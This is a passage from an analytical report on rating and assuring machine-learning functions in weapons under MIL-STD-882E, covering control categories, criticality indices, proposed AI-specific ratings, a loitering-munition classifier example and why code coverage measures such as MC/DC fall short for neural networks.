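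The program now has to do all five kinds of work. Engineers check that the requirements cover a missing or frozen accelerometer reading. They also check whether a corrupted message between components could be mistaken for an arming command, and whether an interruption at the wrong moment could disrupt the distance calculation. They trace the code backward from the arming decision to find everything that can influence it. Testers try distances just short of the limit, out-of-order messages and injected faults.

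The designers' first idea for an independent check is a separate monitor that watches the arming circuit and cuts its power if the rocket has not left the launcher. The switch moves slowly enough for the monitor to act in time, so the function falls into category 2. But the matrix also gives an index of 1 for a Catastrophic mishap in category 2. The design is safer, but the function still needs the same tasks, and the engineers must also analyze the monitor.

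Their second idea is to make the check part of the command. A mechanical switch that closes only under launch acceleration must close before power reaches the arming circuit, so the software's command can no longer arm the warhead on its own. If the program can show that the design meets the conditions for category 3, the index becomes 2 and code-level analysis is no longer required, but the other four kinds of work still are.

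| Design | Control category | Index | Code-level analysis | Risk level if tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No independent check | 1 | 1 | Required | High |
| Monitor can cut the power in time | 2 | 1 | Required | High |
| Launch switch must also close, and the design meets the category 3 conditions | 3 | 2 | Not required | Serious |

A reviewer could reasonably object to the last row. Category 3 requires redundant, independent mechanisms for each defined hazardous condition, and the designers have added only one switch. If the rocket fell off a truck, for example, the impact might close the switch for a moment. The reviewer could insist on a second mechanism for that case or leave the function in category 2. That judgment would determine whether the standard requires anyone to read the source code for safety.

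The switch also needs its own safety analysis because, under the standard, an item that prevents a Catastrophic mishap is safety-critical. It must also be independent in practice. If the designers replaced it with a second program that read the same accelerometer, one faulty sensor could defeat both. If testers later found a defect that sent the arming command early, the risk under the appendix's example criteria would be High in the first design and Serious in the third, where one interlock remains.

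Whitford recommends looking for this kind of redundancy early, whenever a function has an index of 1. One of his examples is the Boeing 777, whose primary flight software runs in three similar channels, each with three dissimilar "lanes" written in different programming languages. A programming mistake in one lane is less likely to appear in the other two. For a munition, a single hardware switch may be more practical than writing the same software three times.

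### Change 1 and the unfinished revision

The Department of Defense issued the first MIL-STD-882 in July 1969 and has revised it several times since. The 2012 revision made the software method an explicit part of the standard. Smith explains that the method is based on the department's 2010 software safety handbook and NATO's AOP-52, and that it uses the handbook's control categories unchanged. The method therefore dates from before neural networks were common in weapon programs. Standards.ie's *MIL-STD-882 Revision E Notice 1* (2022) records a one-page validation notice from February 10, 2022.

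Change 1 followed on September 27, 2023. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, says its main purpose was to add requirements on civilian harm. The other changes were minor, such as updated references and more binding contract language. None of the changes Hales lists affects the software tables.

By then the department was already considering whether to replace the whole standard. Federal agencies must use non-government standards when this is lawful and practical, and a joint working group had begun looking for one in October 2021. It found 31 candidates and drew up ten essential elements that a replacement had to meet. Only GEIA-STD-0010 Rev A, published by the engineering society SAE International, seemed worth a full evaluation.

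The group rejected the standard in December 2022. Its guidance on analyzing hazards from hardware, software and people was insufficient, and it had no mandatory risk matrix. The department also had no license to use it, and its wording was not contractually binding. The most serious problem was probably that the standard did not require anyone to approve a risk before exposing people to it, since the American system depends on a named official accepting whatever risk remains.

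In March 2023, the council that oversees defense standards deferred a decision and told the group to ask standards bodies what else they could offer and to identify the weaknesses of MIL-STD-882E. Hales reports that the group expected identifying the weaknesses to take two or three months, starting in May 2023. In October 2024, slides by DeLuca and Vega titled *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) gave a total of 62 gaps without listing them. The group's voting members were still reviewing the gaps, and the standard could still be kept, replaced or canceled. If the council kept it, the Air Force would prepare a revision, MIL-STD-882F, in increments, and the department would then decide what to put in a further revision, MIL-STD-882G.

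Air Force Materiel Command had already written a draft of MIL-STD-882F in January 2021, before the department decided to set up the working group. Its cover letter called the current standard's guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". According to Green, the draft brought machine learning into the software safety process and defined some AI safety tasks for contractors. It was also meant to include an "Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index" with its own matrix, but both were still under development, and the level of rigor for AI needed more work. Green's August 2023 list of possible updates includes level of rigor tasks for AI, a plan for managing safety data and a machine learning handbook.

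The department had not published MIL-STD-882F by mid-2026. That June, GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) still listed the amended 2012 standard as the current version. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local supplement to its safety rules, dated May 1, also cites MIL-STD-882E with Change 1. Without a finished AI index, engineers must rate a learned function with the same matrix they would use for the arming command.

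## The dispute over how to rate learned functions

The software control category describes what a function can do and what could stop it, regardless of how the developers made it. A neural network that fires a charge with nothing to stop it is in category 1, like the ten-line timer program in the previous section. If the charge could kill someone, both have an index of 1.

Engineers disagree about whether the current rating method is good enough for learned functions. Some would keep it and change the work each rating requires. Others want more levels between software that only advises and software that acts alone, or a rating that also reflects how little engineers know about a network's behavior in new situations.

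### The argument for keeping the rating

The most detailed support for the existing rating comes from *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), which Nagy and Sivapragasam wrote with Loren Edwards, another Navy engineer. The Navy's Ordnance Safety & Security Activity, which chairs the Navy review board, paid for the study. The team designed a hypothetical system in enough detail to analyze, borrowing designs from Navy research.

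In the scenario, two pickup trucks carry two identical robots part of the way to one person, and each robot walks the rest of the way with a package. A mission-planning tool supplies waypoints, which the robots follow by GPS. At a certain distance from the recipient, a switching function transfers navigation to a neural network that searches color and infrared images for the recipient's side profile. The robot then slows, releases the package and holds it out. It may be raining, the streets are busy, and some passers-by look much like the recipient from the side. The developers have some real pictures of recipients but train the network largely on synthetic profiles against synthetic backgrounds.

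The packages are valuable and hazardous, and the team treated delivery to the wrong person as a Catastrophic mishap. A late robot could also cause one, because the recipient leaves after taking the first package and the robot might give the second to somebody else. Another learned function therefore adjusts the robots' speed and direction so that they arrive together. The scenario closely resembles two missiles that must hit one target at the same moment, and the team calls the recognition network a "seeker", a missile term.

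The engineers applied the usual functional hazard analysis, in which a program lists its functions, works out how each could fail, and assigns the severity, control category and index. They found no gaps in how the analysis identifies safety-significant functions. All three ratings were the same whether or not a function was learned.

The reasoning is that a misdelivered package does the same harm whether a programmer's rule or a network chose the recipient, and a guard who checks the recipient's identity would catch the mistake in either case. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities consider it unnecessary to assign a probability to a software cause. A carelessly written ordinary function starts with the same index as a carefully written one, so it would be odd to make an exception only for networks.

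In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues at the University of York take a similar view of autonomous systems in general. They argue that autonomy does not undermine existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) also lists the five existing control categories as relevant to AI and autonomy software.

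However, the Navy finding is weaker evidence than it may appear. The definitions do not include how software is developed, so two functions with the same authority and severity will normally get the same rating. The team had finished analyzing the design but was still building the system, and the study has no record of failures to compare with the ratings.

Functions with the same index can also end up with different levels of assurance. An index of 1 requires code-level analysis, and Nagy and Sivapragasam think it would probably be impossible to complete all the required tasks for a learned function. Their table of stakeholders describes a review board member who knows that the AI matters for safety but has no set of tasks for examining it, a soldier who assumes it is safe, and a program manager who accepts the risk under pressure to meet a military requirement.

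A defender of the rating could reply that the problem lies in the required tasks, and that the automatic High risk for unfinished work already warns whoever has to accept the risk. This reply is reasonably convincing at an index of 1, where the missing task is obvious. At an index of 3, a program could finish every required task by analyzing the requirements and architecture and completing its safety testing, yet still know little about how the network behaves in snow.

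### The AI Type score

Nagy and Sivapragasam keep the index and add a flag for functions that need extra scrutiny. A function scores if its developers built it from approximations of the real world, such as simulations or synthetic images, instead of from an equation that accurately represents the physics. It also scores if they built it from a sample of the cases it could encounter. A score of 1 or more flags the function as an "AI Type".

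To check for approximations, the study suggests asking whether another developer working under the same conditions could have produced different statistics. To check for samples, it suggests asking how large the whole population is. If the training set contained every possible case, the developers could write ordinary code instead and would not need machine learning. The robots' recognition network meets both conditions, since it learned from synthetic images and nobody could collect every view of every recipient.

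Safety engineers then add three columns to the hazard analysis for each flagged function:

- The score and the algorithm. If the algorithm is a network with three or more layers, they also ask whether there is enough training data and whether the developers considered an older method, such as logistic regression.
- The reason the function needs machine learning at all. The developers might be able to divide the cases into smaller groups and write conventional code for each.
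- The reason the function needs its autonomy. If neither a person nor conventional technology can check it, the program has to document its expected success rate, the source and quality of its training data, and whether an independent outsider will review them.

The study's other three recommendations concern the more detailed analysis of each subsystem. The team tried them on part of the mission planner, a simple statistical classifier that uses 17 attributes to sort situations into five classes. The engineers ask whether a corrupted message could change the classifier's input enough to require more training. If so, they ask whether the developers can find or create enough realistic examples of it. They also check that the training data have the same structure as the data the function will receive in the field.

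As a screening tool, the score is useful but coarse. It would flag a range table that engineers had interpolated from a few hundred test firings, though most people would not call such a table AI. This sort of false alarm does little harm, because the flag only leads to more questions. A more serious weakness is that the score gives little indication of which flagged functions are hardest to analyze. It flags the simple classifier, the image network and the timing function, which updates itself while the robots walk. The two conditions do not separate frozen functions from those that learn in use. The Federal Aviation Administration calls these "learned" and "learning" AI, according to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025).

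The score also does not affect the index. A program could give poor answers to every question and still be required to do the same minimum tasks, unless a review board issued findings based on the answers.

### Finer levels of control

The Army Aviation and Missile Command has a more detailed scale for the relationship between people and AI. Mutuel, in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a set of slides from 2024, lists six levels:

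| Level | Group | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Assistance to a human | The AI augments what a person can do. |
| 1B | Assistance to a human | The AI helps a person think through a decision. |
| 2A | Human-AI teaming | The person and the AI cooperate. |
| 2B | Human-AI teaming | The person and the AI collaborate. |
| 3A | Advanced automation | The AI decides or acts, and a person can override it. |
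| 3B | Advanced automation | The AI decides or acts, and nobody can override it. |

The command's safety office expects programs to seek materiel release for systems at levels 1A to 3A. Materiel release is the Army's approval to issue equipment to troops.

The best argument for finer steps is that the existing categories group together software that operators rely on in very different ways. Software that sharpens a blurred image and software that recommends which vehicle to attack both give an operator information, but the second replaces much more of the operator's own judgment. An assessor using the Army scale would probably rate them 1A and 1B, and so ask different questions about each.

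Test pilots already use detailed scales to rate how people and machines work together. On one ten-point scale, a pilot rates a task's workload by how much spare capacity it leaves. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine, nobody has yet developed a rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI. The existing scales assume a human pilot, whose skill and judgment influence the score.

The Army levels are part of a wider revision. Mutuel's office had begun updating its software safety regulation for AI, and the slides show several processes to adapt, including the criteria for severity and control authority and the choice of level of rigor. The office also wants to move toward assessing together two kinds of risk that the Army has treated separately, those of the equipment itself and those of its use in operations. An assessor would then have to consider the operators' training and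 tactics as well as the software. The command that receives the equipment would monitor the AI in service and report what happened.

For this combined assessment, the office recommends supplementing existing methods with system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA. Analysts first identify the losses that the people affected want to avoid. They then diagram who or what controls each part of the system, look for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular context, and work out what could cause them. For example, it could be unsafe if a command to stop an attack never comes, comes too late or ends too soon. Giving a command can also be unsafe, as when a weapon receives an order to attack the wrong vehicle.

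STPA can find accidents in which no part fails, for example when an operator follows a manual that gives too much weight to the display. The office applied it to the Army's plans for future helicopters and found missing interfaces. Mutuel does not consider the method a complete solution for AI.

The main difficulty is that the levels still measure authority, so a handwritten autopilot and a learned one could both be at 3A. The finer divisions may not change the required work either. For a Catastrophic mishap, a decision that a person can override in time would probably fall in category 2, and one that nobody can override would probably fall in category 1. Both categories have an index of 1, so the distinction would affect the tasks only if the Army also changed the matrix. Mutuel also gives no conversion from the levels to the control categories. The slides do not explain how cooperation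 differs from collaboration, so assessors who now argue about categories 2 and 3 might argue about levels 2A and 2B instead.

The Army could try the levels without waiting for a new edition of MIL-STD-882E, because the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities allow a program to tailor the category definitions if it justifies the change thoroughly and the appropriate authority approves. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test center, has made smaller changes. Its publication *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) relabels the control categories A to E and treats a Serious software risk as High.

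### A separate rating for uncertainty

Slides for the 2021 Navy study contain a good argument for changing the rating. In *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) compare training an AI with training a person. They write that in both cases expectations have to define a likelihood of success "most of the time", and that the comparison does not apply to traditional code. If likelihood is part of what a program can expect from a learned function, a rating that leaves it out omits something important.

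The unfinished "Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index" in the January 2021 draft of MIL-STD-882F was the most direct attempt to fill this gap. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) makes a related argument without using that index. It argues that existing certification frameworks, designed for deterministic systems, do not accommodate the "non-deterministic failure modes" of AI components. A frozen network is repeatable, though, so the uncertainty lies in how it will respond to untested inputs. The paper adds that systems that keep adapting will be harder to assure than static models.

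Braun, Brettin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Inherent Risk*, give a more general reason to account for uncertainty. They study air defense systems placed among civilians and draw on research into self-driving cars. Weapons operate in an open environment, so their requirements and testing are necessarily incomplete, and some "inherent risk" remains that engineers can treat but never eliminate. Engineers can analyze foreseeable events one at a time, but to allow for events they cannot foresee, they also need an estimate of the total risk, which the software criticality index does not provide.

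The most concrete proposal comes from civil aviation. Aircraft engineers assign software a development assurance level, which, like the level of rigor, determines how carefully they must work. Hardware also gets a quantitative safety objective, a numerical limit on how often it may fail. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) anticipates that learned components will need both an assurance level and a numerical limit on how often they may be wrong.

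Suppose a review board wanted the chance that a weapon attacks a friendly vehicle to be below one in 10,000 per mission. The weapon's camera sees 20 friendly vehicles on a typical mission, and an independent check catches 90 percent of the network's mistakes. If f is the chance that the network mistakes a friendly vehicle for a target, the requirement is roughly:

20 × f × 0.1 < 0.0001

So f must be below one in 20,000. By the 3/p rule from the previous section, showing this with 95 percent confidence would require about 60,000 independent test images of friendly vehicles without a mistake. Testing a network on that many images is far cheaper than launching thousands of rockets, an advantage perception software has over many other weapon functions. But frames taken from a few videos don't count as independent trials, and the test images must also resemble what the weapon will encounter in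 war.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* acknowledges that current aviation guidance does not explain how to derive valid performance requirements for a network from a safety objective. Kroll and Berzins expect performance to be lower in real use than in testing, and ask whether anyone can put a limit on the decline and whether an adversary could cause it. A precise performance figure could therefore give an official more confidence than the evidence supports.

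Another objection is that safety depends on the whole system. Green reproduces a list of lessons associated with the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, including that reliable components are not enough to make a system safe and that probabilistic methods do not guarantee safety. A network that met its numerical target could still contribute to a mishap if the operator misunderstood the display. Braun and colleagues cite the term "risk subsidy" for cases in which a system reduces risk overall but behaves unacceptably in some situations. A weapon could meet the one in 20,000 target across all friendly vehicles and still regularly misidentify one rare type of ambulance as hostile.

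A simpler solution would be to make the index of every learned function one step stricter, but this would do little where the danger is greatest. For a Catastrophic mishap, categories 1 and 2 already have an index of 1, the strictest level. In category 3, the index would change from 2 to 1, which would add code-level analysis, but reviewers can learn very little about a trained network that way. The change would help more in category 4, where moving from 3 to 2 would add an analysis of the design.

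Excessive caution in defense can also cause harm. Braun and colleagues include the harm from an undefended attack in the balance of risks, though they warn that it is extremely hard to calculate. If a penalty kept an effective air defense system out of service, the people it should have protected would be exposed to that harm. An error target alongside the index therefore seems more useful than a penalty within it, as long as the program reports the error rate separately for the conditions and types of object that matter.

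### An example: the classifier in a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose one carries a camera and a neural network that developers trained on real and synthetic images to recognize armored vehicles. The mishap is an attack on a friendly or civilian vehicle. People disagree about whether such a mistake belongs in a safety review, but this example assumes that it does and that its severity is Catastrophic.

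In the first version, the network only draws boxes around possible targets on the operator's screen. The operator watches the full video, chooses a vehicle and orders the attack. The program would probably propose category 4, influential, because the software controls nothing and no mishap follows if the operator does nothing. This gives an index of 3.

A stricter assessor could adopt Whitford's reading, under which category 4 does not cover mishaps that could kill someone. Nagy and Sivapragasam also regard category 3 as the safest possible rating when software provides safety-critical information and the mishap could be Catastrophic. Category 3 gives an index of 2, but it requires several independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition. These might include the operator's judgment and a device that reports the positions of friendly vehicles.

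Without these mechanisms, the assessor might move the function to category 2, with an index of 1. That category is also a poor fit, because its definition for displayed information describes an operator who must immediately take a predetermined action to control a hazard. The box on the screen fits neither definition well, and the choice of category determines whether the program has to analyze the design, or even the code.

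In the second version, the network selects a vehicle and the munition asks the operator to confirm. A person now has to complete the command, which suggests category 3 and an index of 2, again provided the redundant mechanisms exist. But an assessor would also want to know what the operator sees. An operator with 30 seconds of clear video can judge the vehicle independently, while one with three seconds and a small, cropped picture labeled "tank" is mostly judging the network's choice from evidence the network selected. The assessor could reasonably put the latter case in category 2, or even category 1 if the operator has no realistic chance to detect a mistake.

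The dive after confirmation needs its own rating. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a tank, and during the dive the network loses the tank behind smoke and locks onto a nearby truck. If the operator cannot cancel the attack, the function that keeps the munition on its target is in category 1, even though the function that selected the tank is in category 3. A program that rated the whole engagement as one function could miss this difference.

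In the third version, the munition finds and attacks vehicles alone. If nobody can intervene it is in category 1, while an operator who watches the video and has time to abort could justify category 2. The index is 1 in both cases. The ratings for all the versions are below, with the Army levels that seem to fit best:

| Role of the network | Defensible control categories | Index for a Catastrophic mishap | Likely Army level |
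|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights objects | 4, 3 or 2 | 3, 2 or 1 | 1A or 1B |
| Selects a target, and a person confirms | 3, 2 or 1 | 2 or 1 | 2A or 2B |
| Attacks alone, and a person can abort | 2 or 1 | 1 | 3A |
| Attacks alone, and nobody can abort | 1 | 1 | 3B |

The network meets both AI Type conditions in every row, and its weights could be identical throughout. The assessors disagree most about the version that only gives advice and, at least on the required tasks, have the least to argue about when the munition acts alone.

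### Is a trusted adviser only "influential"?

Supporters of category 4 argue that the operator remains free to ignore the boxes. The standard's definitions concern what the software controls and what the operator has to do, so in their view training should address any habit of trusting the boxes too readily. If an assessor could raise the category whenever people tended to believe a display, an ordinary map or fuel gauge might get the same rating as a weapon control.

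But the operator protects against a wrong box only by actually checking it. Suppose the network draws a box around a friendly vehicle with probability e. The operator accepts the box without checking in a share h of cases, and misses the mistake with probability m when checking. The chance of ordering an attack on that vehicle is then:

P = e × [h + (1 − h) × m]

With e = 0.05 and m = 0.01, an operator who always checks would attack about one friendly vehicle in 2,000. If the same operator accepts 90 percent of boxes without checking, the rate rises to about one in 22, close to the network's own error rate. These numbers are invented, but the effect does not depend on them. As h approaches 1, the operator provides almost no protection, even if the manual states that the operator makes the decision.

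According to Kroll and Berzins, this happens because people come to depend on automation, tire of staying alert, misunderstand what mode a system is in and lose skills they no longer practice. They conclude that human supervisors are often ineffective, but consider the problems manageable if designers understand how they arise in a particular system. Workload also matters, since an operator who reports almost no spare capacity on the test pilots' scale is unlikely to examine every box carefully.

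Even an attentive person makes mistakes, and AEDC puts the probability of human error in safety-critical applications between 0.001 and 0.1. An AEDC program that relies on human action as a major safeguard may not rate the mishap's probability below level C, which MIL-STD-882E describes as likely to occur sometime in the life of an item. This rule covers hazards at one test center and does not determine control categories, but a review board could apply the same reasoning to a weapon operator.

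The program's reason for buying the classifier may also weaken its claim to category 4. The program presumably wants the classifier because operators will find targets faster by following the boxes. The boxes would save little time if operators still searched the whole video carefully. Green lists both excessive trust in an AI system and ignoring it as ways the system can fail, and a program that plans for operators to rely on the boxes has more reason to worry about excessive trust.

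A trial could settle much of the argument. Testers would mix false boxes with real ones, under realistic time pressure, and count how often operators accepted the false ones. If operators rejected all 300 false boxes in 300 independent trials, testers could be 95 percent confident that the acceptance rate under those conditions was below about 1 percent, which would be good evidence that the operators were checking. If operators accepted half of the false boxes, category 4 would be hard to defend, and the assessor would have reason to treat the network as if it were selecting targets itself.

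The result might not last, because operators who see the network get hundreds of vehicles right will probably check less. The software's effective control could then increase without any change to its code or weights. A review limited to software updates would miss this, but the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities ask programs to look for new hazards that arise from operational use, which gives a program grounds to repeat the trial after fielding.

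## The required safety tasks and where they fail for neural networks

MIL-STD-882E describes the work for each software criticality index in a line or two. For example, it calls for code analysis at an index of 1 but doesn't explain how to do it or what engineers should submit as proof. The Department of Defense's 2010 handbook provides the methods, and the 2018 Implementation Guide from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities organizes them into tasks that a program can write into a contract.

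The services wrote the *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook Implementation Guide* because programs new to software safety struggled to extract the tasks from the handbook's 344 pages. These programs typically copied the standard's short table into their safety plans and never specified what evidence they would produce (Smith, 2017). The joint weapon safety boards endorsed the first edition of the guide in June 2016.

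### The 13 process tasks

The guide calls the government office that buys the weapon the acquirer, and the organization that builds it the developer. Their work runs in this order:

1. The acquirer writes a safety management plan and puts its requirements into the contract.
2. The developer responds with its own safety plan, including a table of level of rigor tasks.
3. Safety engineers list the possible mishaps and hazards, look for causes and make a first estimate of risk.
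4. They list the system's functions, work out how each could fail, and give each safety-significant software function an index.
5. They mark the requirements that contribute to a hazard or reduce it, and write any that are missing.
6. As the design matures, they trace each hazard to its causes in hardware, software and human error.
7. They finish the requirements analysis using what they have learned from the design.
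8. They trace every safety requirement to the design and code, and back to the hazard it addresses.
9. They analyze the code of functions with an index of 1.
10. They help plan the software tests.
11. They monitor the tests and follow up any failures.
12. They assess the remaining risk, which someone must accept before the system exposes people to it.
13. They review changes and operating experience for as long as the weapon is in service.

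The index has its main effect in the guide's Appendix A, which breaks this work into about a hundred smaller tasks. By Smith's count, 49 of them form a baseline for every program, though some apply only if the contract asks for them. The rest depend on the index:

| Level of rigor | Tasks beyond the baseline | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 27 | Trace safety requirements to hazards and design, run unit tests, and review every test case for safety |
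| 3 | 38 | Trace requirements to code, check that tests run every statement, and retest updated functions in full |
| 2 | 49 | Separate critical functions from less critical ones, analyze interfaces, test abnormal inputs, and validate simulations |
| 1 | 54 | Analyze the code in detail and achieve modified condition/decision coverage |

Levels 1 and 2 differ by only five tasks, all of which concern code. Engineers follow each safety function through the code to confirm that every path ends where it should. They verify that every variable and functional statement in a safety-critical module has a predefined behavior. They walk through the code in detail, inspect it for faults it could introduce, and write tests that meet the strictest coverage measure.

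A function at level 3 already needs tests that run every statement and a trace from its requirements to its code, so a neural network can have difficulties well before it reaches an index of 1.

### Who can drop a task

Programs can tailor the task table. The developer's programmers and testers can propose omitting tasks that seem poor value, provided they explain the safety risk of doing so. The acquirer and the program's system safety working group must approve every change. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities also strongly recommend getting agreement from the review boards, which will otherwise first learn of the omission when they examine the evidence.

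They prefer that programs change the level at which a task applies rather than its wording. In their example of a justified exception, a hurried program with an extraordinary number of safety requirements limits one review to the safety-critical ones. They warn that cuts made to save money or time will probably add risk, or at least make the evidence harder for the boards to accept. The first edition of the guide encouraged programs to tailor the table. The 2017 revision told them only to assess whether they should, and Smith lists this as one of the revision's two most important changes.

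A developer might ask to remove the five code tasks for a neural network, arguing that they do not apply. The acquirer could agree, but the tailored table must still meet the intent of MIL-STD-882E, which requires code analysis at an index of 1. Unless the developer offers a substitute for the removed tasks, the program would still fall short of that standard.

### Code-level analysis and MC/DC

For code-level analysis, engineers pick out the functions with an index of 1, find the code that carries them out, decide what they need to learn, and then read the code. The guide's questions include whether the programmers interpreted the requirements correctly, whether steps happen in the right order, whether two processes could corrupt the same data, and whether the code does anything nobody intended.

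The Department of Defense handbook describes several methods, from data-flow diagrams to mathematical proof. Inspection, in which an analyst reads the source code looking for errors, is the most common and the least rigorous. Analysts often work from "clue lists" of past mistakes, such as loops that stop at the wrong count.

One of the handbook's rules is that software should not represent "safe" and "armed" as 0 and 1, because one flipped bit would then arm the weapon. At least four bits should have to change to turn the safe code into the armed one, and the two codes should not be exact opposites. The codes 00000 and 11110 satisfy both conditions. An analyst who knows the rule can check it in a few seconds by finding the line that defines the codes.

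Testers complement this reading by writing tests from the requirements and measuring how much of the code those tests exercise. The handbook defines three measures, each stricter than the one before. Statement coverage means every statement has run at least once. Decision coverage means every decision has had each possible outcome. Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, also requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own.

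Suppose the rocket launcher's software contains this decision:

fire if (command received) AND (hatch closed)

It has two conditions, and MC/DC needs three tests:

| Test | Command received | Hatch closed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Fire |
| 2 | Yes | No | Hold |
| 3 | No | Yes | Hold |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the hatch and give different results, so the hatch independently affects the result. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the command.

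Suppose the programmer typed OR by mistake. A tester could achieve decision coverage with test 1 and a test in which both answers are "no", and the faulty code would pass both. Test 2 would expose the error, because the launcher would fire with its hatch open. A decision with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, but MC/DC usually needs only 11 tests.

Coverage is useful because ordinary software changes its behavior at decisions that programmers wrote, so a decision that no test has exercised points to untested behavior. According to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), code that requirements-based tests leave unexercised can indicate unintended functions, or gaps in the tests or requirements. Full coverage does not prove that code is correct, because if a requirement is wrong, tests based on it will confirm the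 wrong behavior.

### Hazards, interfaces and the code around a network

Much of this process applies unchanged to the launcher's camera network, which blocks firing when someone is standing behind the tube. The early tasks depend on what the function does and what happens if it fails. Engineers can list the network's hazards, assign its index and write requirements for the rest of the launcher without knowing the network's weights.

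The guide's advice on fault trees suits networks especially well. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities recommend setting the software's probability of failure to one, which for the launcher means assuming the network always misses the person. The tree then shows what else would prevent an injury, such as a loader's hand switch, and how much the design relies on the network.

The search for causes has to stop sooner than usual for a neural network, though. Engineers can trace a failure in handwritten software to a particular module, but they cannot trace a network's failure to particular weights, even if they suspect that the training images included too few kneeling soldiers. The guide expects analysts to justify the level at which they stop, and for a network they would have to say that they could not understand anything below it.

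Interface analysis still works, because a network receives and sends ordinary data. Engineers can check the image's size, color channel order and age, and the range of the scores. These checks matter more than they might for other software, since a network seldom rejects bad input. If the camera sends the blue channel in place of the red one, the network will still produce a score, and the score may look normal.

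The software around the network is ordinary code. It loads the weights, resizes the picture, compares the score with a limit, and enables or blocks the launcher. All the required safety tasks apply to it, including inspection and MC/DC. The short program that performs the network's arithmetic is no harder to check. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which describes developing a network to recognize airport signs, left source code out of its analysis of certification problems because generating code from a network differs little from normal practice.

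Other tasks work for the network as a whole but not for its parts. Developers can run the network on its own processor so a fault in it cannot disturb the firing circuit, but they cannot separate the weights used to recognize people from those used to recognize equipment, because the same weights usually serve both purposes. After retraining, testers can rerun every test, as the guide requires for an updated function, but they cannot pick out the parts most likely to have changed and examine those more closely.

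Beginning at level 2, the guide requires that simulations used to verify safety be validated against real hardware and data. This requirement becomes more important if testers rely on synthetic images. A program would have to extend it to the simulator that produced the training images, because a mistake there could affect every weight in the network.

### Tracing and testing without detailed requirements

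Requirements tracing is meant to link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check it and the results of those tests. The trace shows that the software does everything it should and contains nothing extra. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes this process under DO-178C, the main software standard for civil aircraft, which the weapon guide also lists as a reference.

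The trace for the launcher's hatch rule might end at four lines of code, but the trace for the requirement to detect 99 percent of people ends at the whole network. The network uses the same lines of code to multiply and add for every other object, so the trace is complete but doesn't show a reviewer which part to check. It also cannot show that the network does nothing beyond its requirements, because a learned behavior, such as reacting to open hatches, has no line of code of its own.

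Developers can still trace a network's requirements to its data, software, training process and test results, as proposed in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* by Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at the aviation company Xwing (2023). A reviewer could then check which images support the 99 percent requirement and find that none were taken in snow. This helps reviewers find gaps in the data, but it does not show what the network learned from the images it had.

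Test coverage has to change in a similar way. The guide requires a test case for each safety requirement at level 2 or above. One picture of a person would formally satisfy that rule, but showing with 95 percent confidence that the network misses fewer than 1 percent of people would take about 300 independent pictures without a miss, by the 3/p rule.

Testers also cannot fill the gap by working through more detailed requirements, since nobody wrote any. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* concludes that if the trained model itself takes the place of those requirements, testers cannot show that they have covered them and so cannot meet the corresponding DO-178C objective.

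Tests of abnormal input are easier to adapt, at least in part. The guide calls for values such as zero, out-of-range numbers and invalid messages, and testers can feed the network a black frame, a frozen one or a file of the wrong size. With ordinary software, testers can also try values on either side of a known boundary, such as the distance at which a rocket may arm. But nobody can write down where a network's boundary lies between pictures it scores as "person" and pictures it does not.

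Nagy and Sivapragasam note that testers could in theory try every input for some designs, which might avoid these difficulties, but that this would take far too long even for small systems. A picture of 10 by 10 points, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions. At a billion pictures a second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years.

### Full coverage of a small network

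MC/DC fails in an unexpected way for networks, because it is too easy to achieve. A network small enough to work through by hand shows why. Suppose it receives two numbers from an infrared camera: x, the brightness of a spot behind the launcher, and y, the brightness of the ground around it. It has two units and calculates a score s:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)

h₂ = max(0, y − x)

s = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

The launcher may not fire if s is above 0.2. The first unit responds to a spot warmer than the ground, and the second to a cooler one. Training sets the weights v₁ and v₂.

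One developer trains the network on pictures taken in cool weather, when people are always brighter than the ground, and gets v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0. Another includes pictures from a desert, where the ground can be hotter than a person, and gets v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 1. Both networks run exactly the same code:

| Scene | x | y | Cool-weather network | Network with desert pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on cool ground | 0.8 | 0.3 | s = 0.5, blocks firing | s = 0.5, blocks firing |
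| Nobody there | 0.3 | 0.3 | s = 0, allows firing | s = 0, allows firing |
| Person on hot ground | 0.4 | 0.9 | s = 0, allows firing | s = 0.5, blocks firing |

The code contains two decisions. The first is in a short routine, shared by both units, that returns a number if it is positive and zero otherwise. The second compares the score with 0.2. In the first scene, the routine receives 0.5 from one unit and −0.5 from the other, so it takes both branches. The score is above 0.2 in the first scene and below it in the second. Each decision has only one condition, so these two scenes achieve full statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC.

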